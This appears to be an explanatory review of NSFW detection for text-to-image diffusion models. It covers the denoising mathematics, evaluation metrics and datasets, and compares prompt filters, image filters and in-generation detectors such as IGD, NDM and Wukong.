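# Detecting NSFW content during diffusion image generation

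## How a diffusion model makes an image and how detectors are scored

A text-to-image diffusion model, such as Stable Diffusion or Flux, turns a written description into a picture by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps. Some of the pictures are sexual, violent or otherwise unsuitable for a general audience, and these are usually labelled NSFW, "not safe for work". Most research uses seven categories: sexual content, violence, self-harm, harassment, hate, shocking images and illegal activity. NSFW detection means finding such pictures, or the requests that lead to them, so that a provider can withhold the pictures.

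Users can get unsafe pictures without asking for them. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2022) ran Stable Diffusion 1.4 without safeguards on 4,703 prompts from real users. A toxicity checker rated only 1.5% of the prompts as toxic, but image classifiers judged 39% of the pictures inappropriate, ranging from 34% to 52% across seven categories. The true share is probably lower, because the classifiers also flagged harmless pictures, at a rate Schramowski and colleagues put at roughly 9%. A follow-up, *Mitigating Inappropriateness in Image Generation* (2023), ran the same benchmark on a wider range of models and found that all of them produced inappropriate content.

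A provider can check for NSFW content at three points. A prompt filter checks the text before generation starts, and an image filter checks the finished picture. The next section covers the weaknesses of both. A detector can also run during generation, using the values that the model computes while it is still working on the image. Several research groups have trained such detectors since August 2025, and Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) named this approach in-generation detection in *Seeing It Before It Happens*.

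The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amends the AI Act, the bloc's general law on artificial intelligence, to ban AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's consent. The ban applies from 2 December 2026. Fines can reach €35 million or, for a company, 7% of worldwide annual turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Besides purpose-built "nudification" apps, the ban covers any marketed system that foreseeably and reproducibly yields such images, unless it has reasonable and adequate safeguards. The recitals give prompt guardrails and content filtering as examples of safeguards. They do not mention checks during generation, but the list is open-ended, so such checks could also count. The ban covers a far narrower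 range of content than "NSFW", and a detector trained on the seven categories cannot tell whether the person in a picture is real or has consented.

### From prompt to picture

*Wukong Framework for Not Safe For Work Detection in Text-to-Image systems* (Liu, Zhang and Long, 2026) divides a Stable Diffusion run into four stages. First, a text encoder, usually from the CLIP model, converts the prompt into a set of vectors. The program then draws a random array of numbers, called the starting latent. A neural network removes noise from this latent, typically over 50 denoising steps, using the text vectors as a second input. Finally, the variational autoencoder (VAE) decoder converts the finished latent into pixels.

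The model works on a latent to reduce computation. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, a picture of 512 by 512 pixels consists of 786,432 numbers (three colour values per pixel), while its latent has 16,384 (4 × 64 × 64). All fifty steps operate on the latent, and the decoder runs only once, at the end, so an image filter has no picture to check until then.

A number called the seed fixes the random starting latent. The same prompt with another seed gives another picture, and sometimes only one of the two is unsafe. For this reason, Liu and colleagues define the detection task over the prompt, the model and the seed, while Yang and colleagues define it over the prompt alone. A prompt filter can give only one answer per prompt, whereas a detector that reads the latent can in principle give a separate answer for every picture.

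### The noise and the two estimates

Training runs in the opposite direction from generation. It starts with the clean latent of a real picture, x_0, and mixes it with random Gaussian noise, ε:

x_t = √ā_t · x_0 + √(1 − ā_t) · ε

Here t is the noise level, x_t is the noisy latent at that level, and ā_t is the share of the original signal's variance that remains. A fixed schedule assigns each level a small number (β_1, β_2 and so on), which is the share of variance that noise replaces at that level. Multiplying the factors (1 − β) for all levels up to t gives ā_t, because each level shrinks the signal left by the previous one. ā_t is close to 1 at low noise and close to 0 at the highest level.

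The square roots keep the overall spread of the numbers steady, since the squares of the two weights add up to 1. With ā_t = 0.9, the weights are about 0.95 for the picture and 0.32 for the noise. With ā_t = 0.01, they are 0.1 and 0.995, and a person would see only static.

The network receives x_t, the level t and the encoded prompt c, and outputs the predicted noise, ε_θ(x_t, t, c), which is an estimate of the noise in x_t. Here θ stands for the network's learned parameters, which training adjusts to minimize the squared difference between ε and ε_θ. The prediction has the same shape as the latent, with one noise value for every latent value. It also depends on what the prompt describes, and Yang and colleagues built their detector on that dependence.

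Anyone who has the noisy latent and an estimate of its noise can solve the mixing formula for the remaining unknown. The result is the clean-latent estimate, a guess at the finished latent from a point where the work is only partly done:

x̂_0 = (x_t − √(1 − ā_t) · ε_θ) / √ā_t

*FLOWGUARD* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) lists the predicted noise and the clean-latent estimate, x̂_0, as examples of signals that an in-generation detector can read. The estimate often requires no extra computation. For example, DDIM, a widely used scheduler (the procedure that computes each next latent from the current one), already calculates x̂_0 at every step and then adds back a smaller amount of the predicted noise.

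The accuracy of the estimate depends heavily on the noise level. An error in the predicted noise passes into x̂_0 multiplied by √(1 − ā_t)/√ā_t. If the network is off by 0.1 on one value, the clean-latent estimate is off by only 0.03 at ā_t = 0.9. The error grows to 0.17 at ā_t = 0.25 and to about 1.0 at ā_t = 0.01, which is as large as the typical spread of the latent itself. Many pictures are also compatible with near-pure static, and the network is trained to minimize squared error, which favours a prediction that averages over all of them. An early clean-latent estimate therefore decodes to a blur, with rough layout and colour but little detail.

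Generation reverses this process. It starts with random numbers at the highest noise level. Each denoising step uses the network to predict the noise, removes part of the predicted noise and moves to a lower noise level. Steps are numbered from the start of generation, so at step 5 of 50, t is still high and the latent is still mostly noise.

### Classifier-free guidance

A network trained in this way tends to follow the prompt only loosely. The standard remedy is classifier-free guidance. During training the program leaves out the prompt for a random fraction of the examples, so that one network learns to predict noise both with a prompt and without one. During generation the network runs both ways at every step, and the program exaggerates the difference:

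ε̃ = ε(∅) + γ · (ε(c) − ε(∅))

The symbol ∅ stands for an empty prompt and γ for the guidance scale. With γ = 0 the prompt has no effect, and with γ = 1 the formula returns the ordinary prediction for the prompt. Larger values move the result further from the empty-prompt prediction. If the network predicts 0.2 for some value without the prompt and 0.3 with it, a scale of 7.5 gives 0.2 + 7.5 × 0.1 = 0.95. Schramowski and colleagues describe scales up to 20 as typical.

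Each step thus produces three noise arrays: one predicted without the prompt, one predicted with it, and the guided combination of the two. "Predicted noise" can mean any of the three, and the clean-latent estimate can be computed from any of them, so anyone rebuilding a detector from its published description needs to know which one it used.

The gap between two predictions can also carry information about unsafe content. Schramowski and colleagues ran the network a third time at each step, replacing the user's prompt with a list of unsafe concepts. Wherever the user's prompt pulled the latent towards those concepts, their method pushed it away. At its strongest setting, this cut the share of pictures judged inappropriate from 39% to 9%, which is about the classifiers' false alarm rate. The method was meant to steer pictures rather than flag them, but like the later detectors, it relies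 on the fact that a model must represent unsafe content somewhere in its computations to be able to draw it.

### Inside the network

In Stable Diffusion, the network that predicts the noise is a U-Net. It processes the latent at full resolution, then at successively coarser resolutions, and then at finer ones until it returns to the original size. The coarse levels handle overall layout and the fine levels handle detail. Direct links carry information from the downward half of the network to the upward half. The network also computes large arrays of intermediate values, called activations, which a detector can also read before the noise prediction is finished.

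The prompt enters through cross-attention layers, which match regions of the image to words. Every position in the latent yields a query vector Q. Every token of the prompt, a word or part of a word, yields a key vector K and a value vector V. The layer then computes

softmax(Q·Kᵀ / √d) · V

where d is the length of the vectors. The product Q·Kᵀ scores how well each position fits each token, and the softmax function turns the scores for one position into weights that add up to 1. The position then receives a mixture of the value vectors according to those weights. If one plots the weights for a single word over all positions, the result is a rough map of where the network is placing the thing that the word names. Liu and colleagues plotted such maps for the prompt "car" in Stable Diffusion XL, a larger member of the family, and the region of the car scored higher than its surroundings even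 at early denoising steps.

Many newer models, including PixArt, Flux and Qwen-Image, replace the U-Net with a diffusion transformer. The transformer cuts the latent into small patches, treats each patch as a token, much as a language model treats words, and passes the whole sequence through a stack of similar blocks at one fixed resolution. PixArt keeps separate cross-attention layers for the prompt. Flux and Qwen-Image process text and image tokens in a common attention computation, so they have no exact counterpart to the U-Net cross-attention layer that a detector might read.

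Many newer models use flow matching, in which the network predicts a velocity instead of noise. In the common version, the mixture follows a straight line between picture and noise, x_t = (1 − t) · x_0 + t · ε, with t running from 0 to 1, and the velocity is the direction along that line, v = ε − x_0. Both earlier signals can still be computed, the clean-latent estimate as x_t − t · v and the noise estimate as x_t + (1 − t) · v. But a classifier trained on one model's noise arrays does not carry over, because it has never had velocities as input and the shape of the latent also differs between models. The FlowGuard study by Yang and colleagues treats this transfer problem as its central difficulty.

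### Scoring a detector

Nearly every detector outputs a score that is higher when the content is more likely to be unsafe. Someone then has to choose a threshold above which the system flags the content. Suppose we test a detector on 100 unsafe and 100 harmless prompts and get the following results at two thresholds.

| Threshold | Unsafe prompts flagged | Harmless prompts flagged | Accuracy | F1 |
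|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 90 of 100 | 5 of 100 | 92.5% | 0.92 |
| 0.4 | 95 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 87.5% | 0.88 |

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of unsafe prompts that the detector flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless prompts that it flags. Accuracy is the share of all prompts that it labels correctly. At the higher threshold, it correctly labels 90 unsafe and 95 harmless prompts out of 200, an accuracy of 92.5%. Precision is the share of flagged prompts that are unsafe, here 90 of 95, or 94.7%. F1 is twice the product of precision and TPR divided by their sum, which here is 0.92.

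A lower threshold catches more NSFW requests but also flags more harmless ones, so a TPR means little without the matching FPR. Papers therefore fix one of the two rates and report the other. The imaginary detector has a TPR of 90% at 5% FPR, and an FPR of 20% at 95% TPR. A provider that wanted to catch 95% of NSFW requests would have to refuse 20% of harmless ones.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a choice of threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. With 100 of each there are 10,000 pairs, and an AUROC of 0.96 means the unsafe prompt has the higher score in 9,600 of them. A detector that guesses at random has an expected AUROC of 0.5.

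These measures can disagree. When Yang and colleagues tried a three-layer version of their classifier on a test set that was half unsafe and half harmless, it reached an AUROC of 96.47% but an accuracy of only 50.15%. It ranked the prompts very well, but its yes-or-no answers were about as accurate as guessing, presumably because almost all the scores fell on the same side of the threshold. Moving the threshold would fix that, but in practice someone has to choose it in advance, using data other than the test set. Accuracy also depends on the share of requests that are unsafe. If only one request in a hundred is unsafe, a detector that never flags anything is right 99% of the time.

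### The prompts behind the numbers

Researchers need labeled prompts to compute any of these figures. For unsafe prompts, many use I2P ("inappropriate image prompts"), which Schramowski and colleagues released with *Safe Latent Diffusion*. They wrote 26 keywords and phrases to describe the seven categories, searched for each on Lexica, an online gallery of Stable Diffusion images, and collected the prompts behind the top 250 images. After they removed duplicates, 4,703 prompts remained, with an average length of 20 tokens.

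Lexica's search matches the keyword to the image, not the prompt, which is why so few I2P prompts contain offensive language. It also means that nobody wrote the prompts as a set of unsafe requests. Schramowski and colleagues say the prompts are not guaranteed to produce inappropriate images. In their test of ten images per prompt, the classifiers found nothing inappropriate in about six out of ten images. The dataset includes an estimate of how often each prompt leads to an inappropriate image, and it marks prompts that mostly do as "hard". A study that labels every I2P prompt as unsafe does not use this information.

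The harmless examples usually come from MSCOCO (Microsoft Common Objects in Context), a collection of everyday photographs captioned by human annotators. Yang and colleagues count 123,287 images with five captions each. To train their classifier, they used the first caption of each image as a prompt, drew 1,400 of these at random, and combined them with 1,400 prompts from I2P, 200 per category. The two collections differ in more than safety, because I2P contains requests that people typed into an image generator, while MSCOCO contains descriptions of existing photographs. How much a high score means therefore depends partly on the choice of test data.

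## What prompt filters and image filters miss

### Word lists and text classifiers

The simplest prompt filter is a list of forbidden words. *Latent Guard* (Liu, Khakzar and colleagues, 2024) reports that Midjourney, a commercial image generator, refuses prompts that contain certain words. Checking a prompt against a list takes almost no computation, but a user can often get around the filter by rephrasing the request. A list also doesn't account for context, so one that includes "knife" would block a prompt for a picture of someone slicing bread with a knife.

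Text classifiers replace the list with a trained model. One popular example is a small language model fine-tuned on 14,317 Reddit posts to output a score between 0 and 1. OpenAI's moderation service returns a score for each of 13 categories, and a provider can use the highest as the overall score. A provider can also ask a large language model whether a prompt is unsafe.

Classifiers handle rephrasing better, but many were trained on forum posts and comments, and a prompt can produce an unsafe image without containing offensive language. Yang, Shi and colleagues ran seven prompt filters on 647 I2P prompts and 647 MSCOCO captions. OpenAI's service had the highest AUROC, 88.88%, but an accuracy of only 57.50%, most likely because its standard threshold let most I2P prompts through. The labels may also account for some of the low accuracy, since the researchers counted every I2P prompt as unsafe.

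### Filters that read the encoded prompt

Latent Guard, the filter that Liu, Khakzar and colleagues built, works on the vectors that the generator's text encoder produces anyway. The operator supplies a list of unwanted concepts, such as "murder", and the encoder converts each concept into vectors too. A small cross-attention layer then compares the prompt with one concept at a time. The concept supplies the query and the prompt's tokens supply the keys and values, so the tokens related to the concept get the most weight. In "a man gets murdered", most of the weight should fall on the last word. The result is one vector for the prompt, h_p, and one for the concept, h_c. The filter blocks the prompt if, for at least one concept on the list,

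D(h_c, h_p) < γ

where D is the cosine distance, which is small when two vectors point in similar directions, and γ is a threshold.

To train the layer, Liu, Khakzar and colleagues had a language model write unsafe prompts based on 578 concepts, along with a harmless version of each that replaced the concept but kept the rest of the sentence, such as "a man gets kissed". Training pulls the vector of the unsafe prompt towards the concept and pushes the vector of the harmless version away. Without the harmless versions, the AUROC on prompts that replace the concept with a synonym fell from 0.914 to 0.607.

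The resulting dataset, CoPro, has 226,104 prompts. The table shows accuracy on test sets that were half unsafe and half harmless, so guessing would score 50%.

| Prompt filter | Prompt contains the listed concept | Prompt contains a synonym | Time per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 80.5% | 54.9% | not reported |
| Language model with 7 billion parameters | 74.7% | 76.4% | 0.383 seconds |
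| Latent Guard | 86.8% | 82.8% | about 1 millisecond |

Latent Guard is fast partly because the generator has to encode the prompt anyway and the operator can compute the concept vectors in advance. It needs about 13 MB of extra memory. The operator can also add concepts without retraining, and accuracy was 86.7% on 145 concepts not used in training.

However, the filter depends heavily on its list of concepts. Its accuracy was 70.1% on a mix of I2P prompts and MSCOCO captions, even though Liu, Khakzar and colleagues had tuned the threshold for that dataset. With only a random tenth of the concepts, accuracy fell to 56.1%.

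*GuardT2I* (Yang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to turn the encoded prompt back into ordinary language. The filter searches this reconstruction for sensitive words and compares it with the prompt the user typed. The two nearly match for an ordinary prompt but often differ greatly for an adversarial one, which someone has written or optimised to pass a safeguard. A large mismatch is enough for the filter to refuse the request, and a moderator can read the reconstruction to see why. According to the survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024), a related tool, POSI, uses a language model to rewrite malicious prompts into safe ones instead of refusing them.

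Ahn and Jung (2025), in *Mitigating Sexual Content Generation via Embedding Distortion in Text-conditioned Diffusion Models*, object that such filters need extra training or slow down generation, and that they handle ambiguous wording poorly. The paper proposes a rival method that alters the text encoder itself. Yang, Gao and colleagues say GuardT2I adds no time for ordinary prompts. Their diagrams show it stopping a generation that has already started, so it presumably runs alongside the early denoising steps, which still takes extra computing power.

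Unlike a word list, Latent Guard and GuardT2I use the generator's own encoding of the prompt. But that encoding is the same for every seed and does not depend on the network that generates the image.

### Image filters

The safety checker distributed with Stable Diffusion uses CLIP, a pair of encoders that give similar vectors to matching pictures and texts. The checker encodes the picture and compares the result with stored vectors for a fixed set of unwanted concepts. If the picture's similarity to any concept exceeds that concept's threshold, the program withholds the picture. The concepts concern sexual content, so the checker offers little protection against violence or hate.

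Other image classifiers detect specific objects. NudeNet, for example, locates body parts, and someone has to decide which ones count as NSFW. When Ahn and Jung ran it on images that Stable Diffusion 1.5 generated from I2P prompts, 482 of its 851 detections were feet, bellies or armpits.

Newer moderators are often vision-language models, which take an image and a plain-language question as input. A provider can ask about all seven categories at once and change its policy by changing the question. The answers still depend on the question's wording and on how the model classifies borderline cases.

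Whichever classifier it uses, the provider must generate the whole picture before checking it, so rejecting the picture wastes all that computation. Rejecting a video wastes even more, because a video takes tens of times longer to generate than a picture, according to *Towards Understanding Unsafe Video Generation* (Pang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024). Providers can also combine filters. Liu, Khakzar and colleagues report that OpenAI's DALL·E 3 used word lists, a language model and an image classifier.

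An image filter has the advantage of checking the actual output, so it does not have to predict what a model will do with a prompt. The same filter also works on images from any generator, including one whose internals are secret.

### One prompt, ten pictures

To find out how much the seed matters, Liu, Zhang and Long generated ten pictures per prompt, each with a different seed. They used prompts from I2P, CoPro and a new dataset, Wukong-Demons, named after their detector, Wukong. To build the new dataset, they had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini list 50 visual concepts for each of the seven categories, then generated 20 prompts for each concept. The dataset has 7,640 prompts and 76,400 pictures.

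| Dataset | Unsafe pictures | Prompts with at least one unsafe picture in ten |
|---|---|---|
| I2P | 32.28% | 82.77% |
| CoPro (includes harmless prompts) | 21.35% | 56.14% |
| Wukong-Demons | 54.29% | 90.26% |

The prompt affects the risk of an unsafe picture but often does not determine the outcome. If the prompt alone determined the outcome, all ten pictures from a prompt would have the same label, and the two percentages in each row would be equal. In I2P, 32.28% of pictures were unsafe, but 82.77% of prompts gave at least one unsafe picture. That share would have been about 98% if every picture had the same 32.28% chance of being unsafe, whatever the prompt.

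Among I2P prompts that produced any unsafe images, an average of 3.9 out of ten images were unsafe. Blocking such a prompt withholds about six acceptable images, and allowing it lets about four unsafe ones through. A better prompt filter can't remove this error, because all ten images come from the same text.

These figures depend on how the pictures were labelled. For Wukong-Demons, Liu, Zhang and Long asked GPT-4o-mini whether each picture contained each of the seven kinds of content. They also ran OpenAI's moderation model on the picture and counted it as "unsafe" if the highest category score exceeded 0.5. When the two models disagreed, they gave GPT-4o-mini the moderation result as text and asked it to reconsider. They then checked about 10% of the pictures by hand, mainly those on which the models had disagreed. They report high agreement between the final labels and human judgment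 but give no figure. Because the manual check concentrated on disagreements, it would have missed most cases in which both models made the same mistake.

Labelling errors probably inflate the share of prompts with at least one unsafe picture. If the labeller wrongly flags 5% of harmless pictures, a prompt that only ever gives harmless pictures still has a 40% chance of at least one flag in ten pictures. Some labels also depend on fine distinctions. In one published example, Liu, Zhang and Long used two seeds for a sentence about lovers touching, and both pictures show hands. The labeller judged one harmless and artistic, and marked the other as sexual because it suggested intimacy. Another reviewer might well have given both the same label.

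Even so, prompt filters do worse when prompts are labeled by the generated image rather than by their text. Liu, Zhang and Long tested seven filters this way, and the best, OpenAI's moderation service, reached AUROCs between 0.78 and 0.84 on the three datasets. Latent Guard scored 0.74 on CoPro, but its developers had measured 0.985 on CoPro prompts with text-based labels. The two tests used different mixtures of prompts, so the change of label may not explain the whole drop.

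The content a prompt produces depends on the model as well as the seed. Pang and colleagues gave the same prompts to three video generators, all built on versions of Stable Diffusion. Each produced between 931 and 945 unsafe videos, but the kinds of content differed. MagicTime produced 445 pornographic and 39 political videos, while VideoCrafter produced 353 and 79. A prompt filter that uses no information about the generator cannot account for these differences.

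### What the internal state adds

Many image generators use a deterministic scheduler, which adds no fresh noise after the start. DDIM is deterministic in its usual setting. Each denoising step is then a fixed function of the current latent, the noise level and the encoded prompt:

x_next = F_θ(x_t, t, c)

Here F_θ is the network and the scheduler together, so the prompt, seed, model weights and settings such as guidance scale and step count fully determine the picture.

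The internal state therefore holds no information about the picture that is not already in these inputs. Someone who had all of them could find out exactly what the picture will show, but in practice only by running the model. Giving a text classifier the seed would not help, because the number has no visible connection to the picture's content.

An internal check can use computation the model has already done. After a few steps, the model has partly turned the particular prompt and noise into a picture, and a small classifier can work from that result. In an example from Liu, Zhang and Long, Stable Diffusion received a prompt for a bloody bathroom scene during the first step and a prompt for a dog on grass during every later step. The finished picture still contained blood. This example shows that a single step can have a lasting effect, but not how often that happens.

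A prompt filter has to predict how the generator will interpret a prompt, but it is trained differently and often uses a different text encoder. Adversarial prompts exploit the cases where its prediction is wrong. An internal check also avoids this mismatch because its signals come from the generator itself. They reflect what the prompt does in that model, whatever the wording, though a classifier can still misclassify them.

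Pang and colleagues describe prompt filters and image filters as the two extremes of one range. Before the first denoising step, a detector has only the prompt and random noise. After the last step, it can examine the whole picture, but it is too late to skip any denoising. A check in between is less certain than a check of the finished picture, but it allows an earlier decision. If the scheduler adds random noise at every step, an early check is even less certain because the later noise can change the picture.

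The approach has practical consequences:

- The check has to run for every picture. If a user requests four pictures from one prompt, the provider needs four checks, where a prompt filter needs only one.
- Covering several generators is expensive. Yang, Pan and colleagues point out that building a dataset from scratch for several models requires large-scale sampling and the extraction of latents at many steps.
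- The operator needs access to the model's internals. The company that runs the generator has this access, but an outside moderation service that receives only prompts or finished pictures does not.

Prompt and image filters are still useful alongside an internal check. *InGuard* (2026) first suppresses unsafe content in the encoded prompt, then checks the latents during generation because some content may survive the text stage in subtle or implicit forms. An image filter could be added as a third step, the only one to examine the finished picture.

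The Wukong paper claims accuracy comparable to that of image filters with much less computation, but it did not measure the comparison. Its appendix explains that the accuracy tests left out image filters because they are generally very accurate but require a lot of computation. The claim rests on Wukong's own scores, such as an AUROC of 0.9547 on Wukong-Demons. Those scores measure how well Wukong predicts a vision-language model's verdict on the finished picture. That model is itself a kind of image filter, so the test cannot show whether Wukong would catch anything the model misses.

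### Who was first

Wukong and IGD appeared within days of each other in August 2025, and each paper claims its detector is the first of its kind. Liu, Zhang and Long write that Wukong is, to the best of their knowledge, the first external safeguard to use intermediate U-Net outputs for NSFW detection. Yang, Shi and colleagues claim more broadly, with the same qualification, that IGD is the first NSFW detector to use the intermediate representations of text-to-image models during generation, and they call it a "third paradigm" alongside prompt filtering and image moderation.

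The idea of checking for unsafe content during generation dates back to at least July 2024, when Pang and colleagues published Latent Variable Defense, a method for video that can stop the process early. They computed the clean-latent estimate at each of 50 denoising steps and trained a separate classifier for every step and every category of unsafe video. Using the first 20 steps, the method reached accuracies of 99%, 92% and 91% on three video generators, in tests with equal numbers of unsafe and harmless videos. They called it "model-read" because it reads the model's internal values without changing them, and placed it between filters and methods that modify the model.

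Neither of the August 2025 papers cites this work, although the "third paradigm" had been in print for a year. Pang and colleagues tested their method only on video but wrote that it applied to all diffusion models. The August papers' claims may hold for still images, and Wukong may be the first detector to read activations inside the U-Net.

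## Classifying the predicted noise

The predicted noise is the easiest internal signal to collect, because the program already computes it at every step. Two detectors from 2025 classify it directly. In-Generation Detection (IGD), by Yang and colleagues, uses the predicted noise at step 5 of 50, while NDM ("noise-driven detection and mitigation") uses it at the first step.

### Why noise can reveal content

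Random noise has nothing to do with a picture's content, but the network's estimate of the noise does. Training minimizes squared error, so the network's output comes close to the average of all the noise arrays that fit its inputs. The mixing formula from the first section then gives

ε_θ ≈ (x_t − √ā_t · x̄_0) / √(1 − ā_t)

where x̄_0 is the average clean latent of all the pictures that fit both the noisy latent and the prompt. If the network receives the same noisy latent with two different prompts, the two predictions differ only through x̄_0. Prompts for similar pictures have similar averages, so they should shift the predicted noise in similar ways. Yang and colleagues make this argument in words: the prediction depends on the prompt, so it should reflect what the prompt asks for.

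The shift is small at first. In Stable Diffusion's standard schedule, ā_t is about 0.006 at the first of 50 steps and about 0.014 at the fifth. The average picture therefore has a weight of about 0.08 in the formula at step 1 and 0.12 at step 5, while the noisy latent has a weight of about 1.

A classifier can still detect the shift because it affects thousands of values at once. Suppose that unsafe prompts move each of the 16,384 values up or down by 0.05 in a fixed pattern, while the random spread of each value is 1. The shift is too small to detect from any single value. But if we add up all the values, weighted by that pattern and scaled so that the random spread of the total is still 1, the total shifts by 0.05 × √16,384 = 6.4, which is enough to separate safe and unsafe prompts almost perfectly. Real unsafe prompts don't share one fixed pattern, so detecting them is harder.

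### What the t-SNE plots show

As evidence that predicted noise reflects content, Yang and colleagues plotted it for three harmless subjects (bicycles, boats and trains) and three unsafe ones (blood, nudity and shootings). They ran Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 50 prompts per subject and recorded the predicted noise at a randomly chosen step. The points for each subject cluster together, and the harmless clusters are largely separate from the unsafe ones.

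The plots use t-SNE, a method for drawing high-dimensional data on a flat map. For each pair of points i and j, it computes a number p_ij, which is large if the points are close together in the original data, and a matching number q_ij from their positions on the map. It then moves the points around the map to minimize

Σ p_ij · log(p_ij / q_ij)

The sum rises steeply when two near neighbours end up far apart, but barely changes when two distant points end up close together. Clusters on the map therefore usually reflect real neighbourhoods in the data. The widths of clusters and the gaps between them mean much less, and both can change with the method's settings.

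The plots support the claim that predicted noise depends on a picture's subject. They are weaker evidence that it reveals whether the picture is safe, because two harmless subjects, bicycles and boats, also separate from each other. None of the three harmless subjects mainly involves people, so the plots can't show whether nudity separates from swimmers on a beach, for example. A t-SNE map provides no rule for classifying a new prompt. Finding out whether such a rule exists requires training a classifier and testing it on prompts it has not seen.

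Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025) made similar plots in *NDM*, with more prompts and at several steps. They ran Stable Diffusion 1.4 on 500 sexual prompts from I2P and 500 captions from MSCOCO. The two groups were most distinct in the first few steps, then gradually merged. Sun and colleagues conclude that the prompt has more influence on the predicted noise early in the process. The formula above suggests this is because x̄_0 initially averages over everything that fits the prompt but later approaches one particular picture, and details vary widely among pictures of the same kind.

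### How IGD works

IGD adds one classifier to an ordinary Stable Diffusion 1.5 run:

1. The model starts its 50 denoising steps as usual.
2. At step 5, the program copies the predicted noise. For a picture of 512 by 512 pixels, this is an array of 4 × 64 × 64 values.
3. The program flattens the array into a single vector of 16,384 numbers.
4. A neural network with five fully connected layers classifies the vector as safe or unsafe.
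5. If the answer is "unsafe", the program stops. Otherwise generation continues unchanged.

In the paper's formula, the classifier's input is the noise predicted with the prompt, before classifier-free guidance amplifies the prompt's effect. Yang and colleagues trained the classifier for 100 passes over the 1,400 I2P prompts and 1,400 MSCOCO captions described in the first section, and used no adversarial prompts.

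In a fully connected layer, every unit computes a weighted sum of all the inputs, so flattening the array discards the information about which values were neighbours. A figure on the left of a picture affects different inputs from one on the right, and the classifier has to learn both cases from examples. A first layer of only 100 units would also need 1.6 million weights, while the training set has 2,800 examples. A classifier of that size could memorize its training set, so only its results on new prompts show how well it works.

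### IGD's results on plain prompts

IGD was tested on the same set as the seven prompt filters in the previous section: 647 I2P prompts from outside the training set and 647 MSCOCO captions. In the first version of the paper, from August 2025, its accuracy was 90.96% and its AUROC was 95.48%. The abstract gives a higher accuracy, 92.45%, which is the average of this result and the one on adversarial prompts.

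At a true positive rate of 95%, IGD's false positive rate was 26.12%. OpenAI's moderation service had the lowest false positive rate of the seven prompt filters, at 44.51%, and GuardT2I's was 56.88%. IGD had an advantage over these filters because its training data came from the same two collections as the test data.

| Category | Unsafe test prompts | AUROC | Unsafe prompts missed | FPR at 95% TPR |
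|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 100 | 95.92% | 12% | 26% |
| Violence | 100 | 95.35% | 13% | 27% |
| Self-harm | 100 | 95.34% | 12% | 29% |
| Harassment | 100 | 96.75% | 10% | 17% |
| Hate | 47 | 99.68% | 2% | 0% |
| Shocking | 100 | 97.52% | 11% | 11% |
| Illegal activity | 100 | 93.55% | 13% | 26% |

The column of missed prompts comes from a comparison with methods that remove concepts from the model, where Yang and colleagues call the figure an "attack success rate". For IGD, it appears to be just the number of missed prompts. Together with the reported accuracies, these numbers imply exactly nine false alarms per 100 captions in every category with 100 prompts, presumably because all of these tests used the same captions.

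On the full test set of 1,294 prompts, an accuracy of 90.96% means 117 errors. The table shows that 72 of these were missed unsafe prompts, so the other 45 were false alarms among the 647 captions. At its standard threshold, IGD thus caught about 89% of unsafe prompts and flagged about 7% of harmless ones. Raising the catch rate to 95% would nearly quadruple the false alarm rate, from 7% to 26%. Some I2P prompts evidently produce noise much like that from an ordinary caption.

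Most of the differences between categories are too small to mean much. With 200 test prompts per category, chance alone can easily move an accuracy of 90% by two points in either direction. The last column is even less stable, because the five or so lowest-scoring unsafe prompts determine the threshold. When Yang and colleagues repeated the test on Stable Diffusion 1.4, the FPR for illegal activity rose from 26% to 58%. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, the FPR for hate rose from zero to almost 30%. The average AUROC stayed at about 96% for all three models.

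Yang and colleagues also trained a version of IGD that sorts prompts into eight classes, the seven unsafe categories and "clean". It correctly classified 93.98% of the clean prompts. Among the unsafe categories, it did best on shocking content, at 67.16%, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. The predicted noise therefore contains some information about the kind of unsafe content, but IGD separates I2P prompts from captions much better than it separates one category from another. This may be partly because the categories overlap, since a picture of a bloody fight could be both violent and shocking.

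### Three layers, five layers or ten

Yang and colleagues chose five layers after comparing three versions of the classifier on the plain prompts.

| Layers | Accuracy | AUROC | FPR at 95% TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50.15% | 96.47% | 16.07% |
| 5 | 90.96% | 95.48% | 26.12% |
| 10 | 89.80% | 92.84% | 45.90% |

The paper describes the change from three layers to five as a clear improvement in accuracy. But the three-layer version is the best of the three by both other measures, and its low accuracy is probably due to a badly placed threshold. Its accuracy of 50.15% means 649 correct answers out of 1,294, two more than a classifier would get by giving every prompt the same label. If nearly all the scores lie between 0.6 and 0.9, for example, a threshold of 0.5 would flag nearly every prompt, while a threshold of 0.75 might separate the groups well.

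Training on equal numbers of safe and unsafe prompts normally prevents this problem, so something may have gone wrong in that training run. Either way, the three-layer version might be the better choice if its threshold were improved. At a 95% true positive rate, it flagged 16% of harmless prompts, compared with 26% for the version that Yang and colleagues adopted.

The table also shows that extra depth made the ranking worse. With so few training examples, this could be overfitting, where a classifier learns accidental features of its training set. It could also mean that the useful information in the noise is simple enough to detect without a deep network.

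### NDM's simpler classifier

NDM assumes that the information is simple. It is designed only for sexual content, especially "implicit" prompts, which contain no explicit language but still lead to sexual pictures because of associations in the model's training data. After flagging a generation, NDM can refuse the request or steer the picture away from sexual content. The conference ACM Multimedia accepted the paper in July 2025, a month before IGD appeared.

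The detector processes the predicted noise from the first step in three stages. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which the training examples vary most, and NDM keeps only the top two, so 16,384 numbers become two. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) then combines these two numbers into one, choosing the combination that puts the averages of the two groups as far apart as possible relative to the spread within each group. Finally, a support vector machine (SVM) places the boundary between the groups. Sun and colleagues write the whole procedure as

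F(X) = sign(wᵀ · W_ldaᵀ · W_pcaᵀ · (X − μ) + b)

Here X is the predicted noise, μ is the average of the training data, the two W matrices perform the PCA and LDA projections, and w and b come from the SVM. Every operation inside the brackets is linear, so the detector is equivalent to comparing one weighted sum of the 16,384 values with a threshold.

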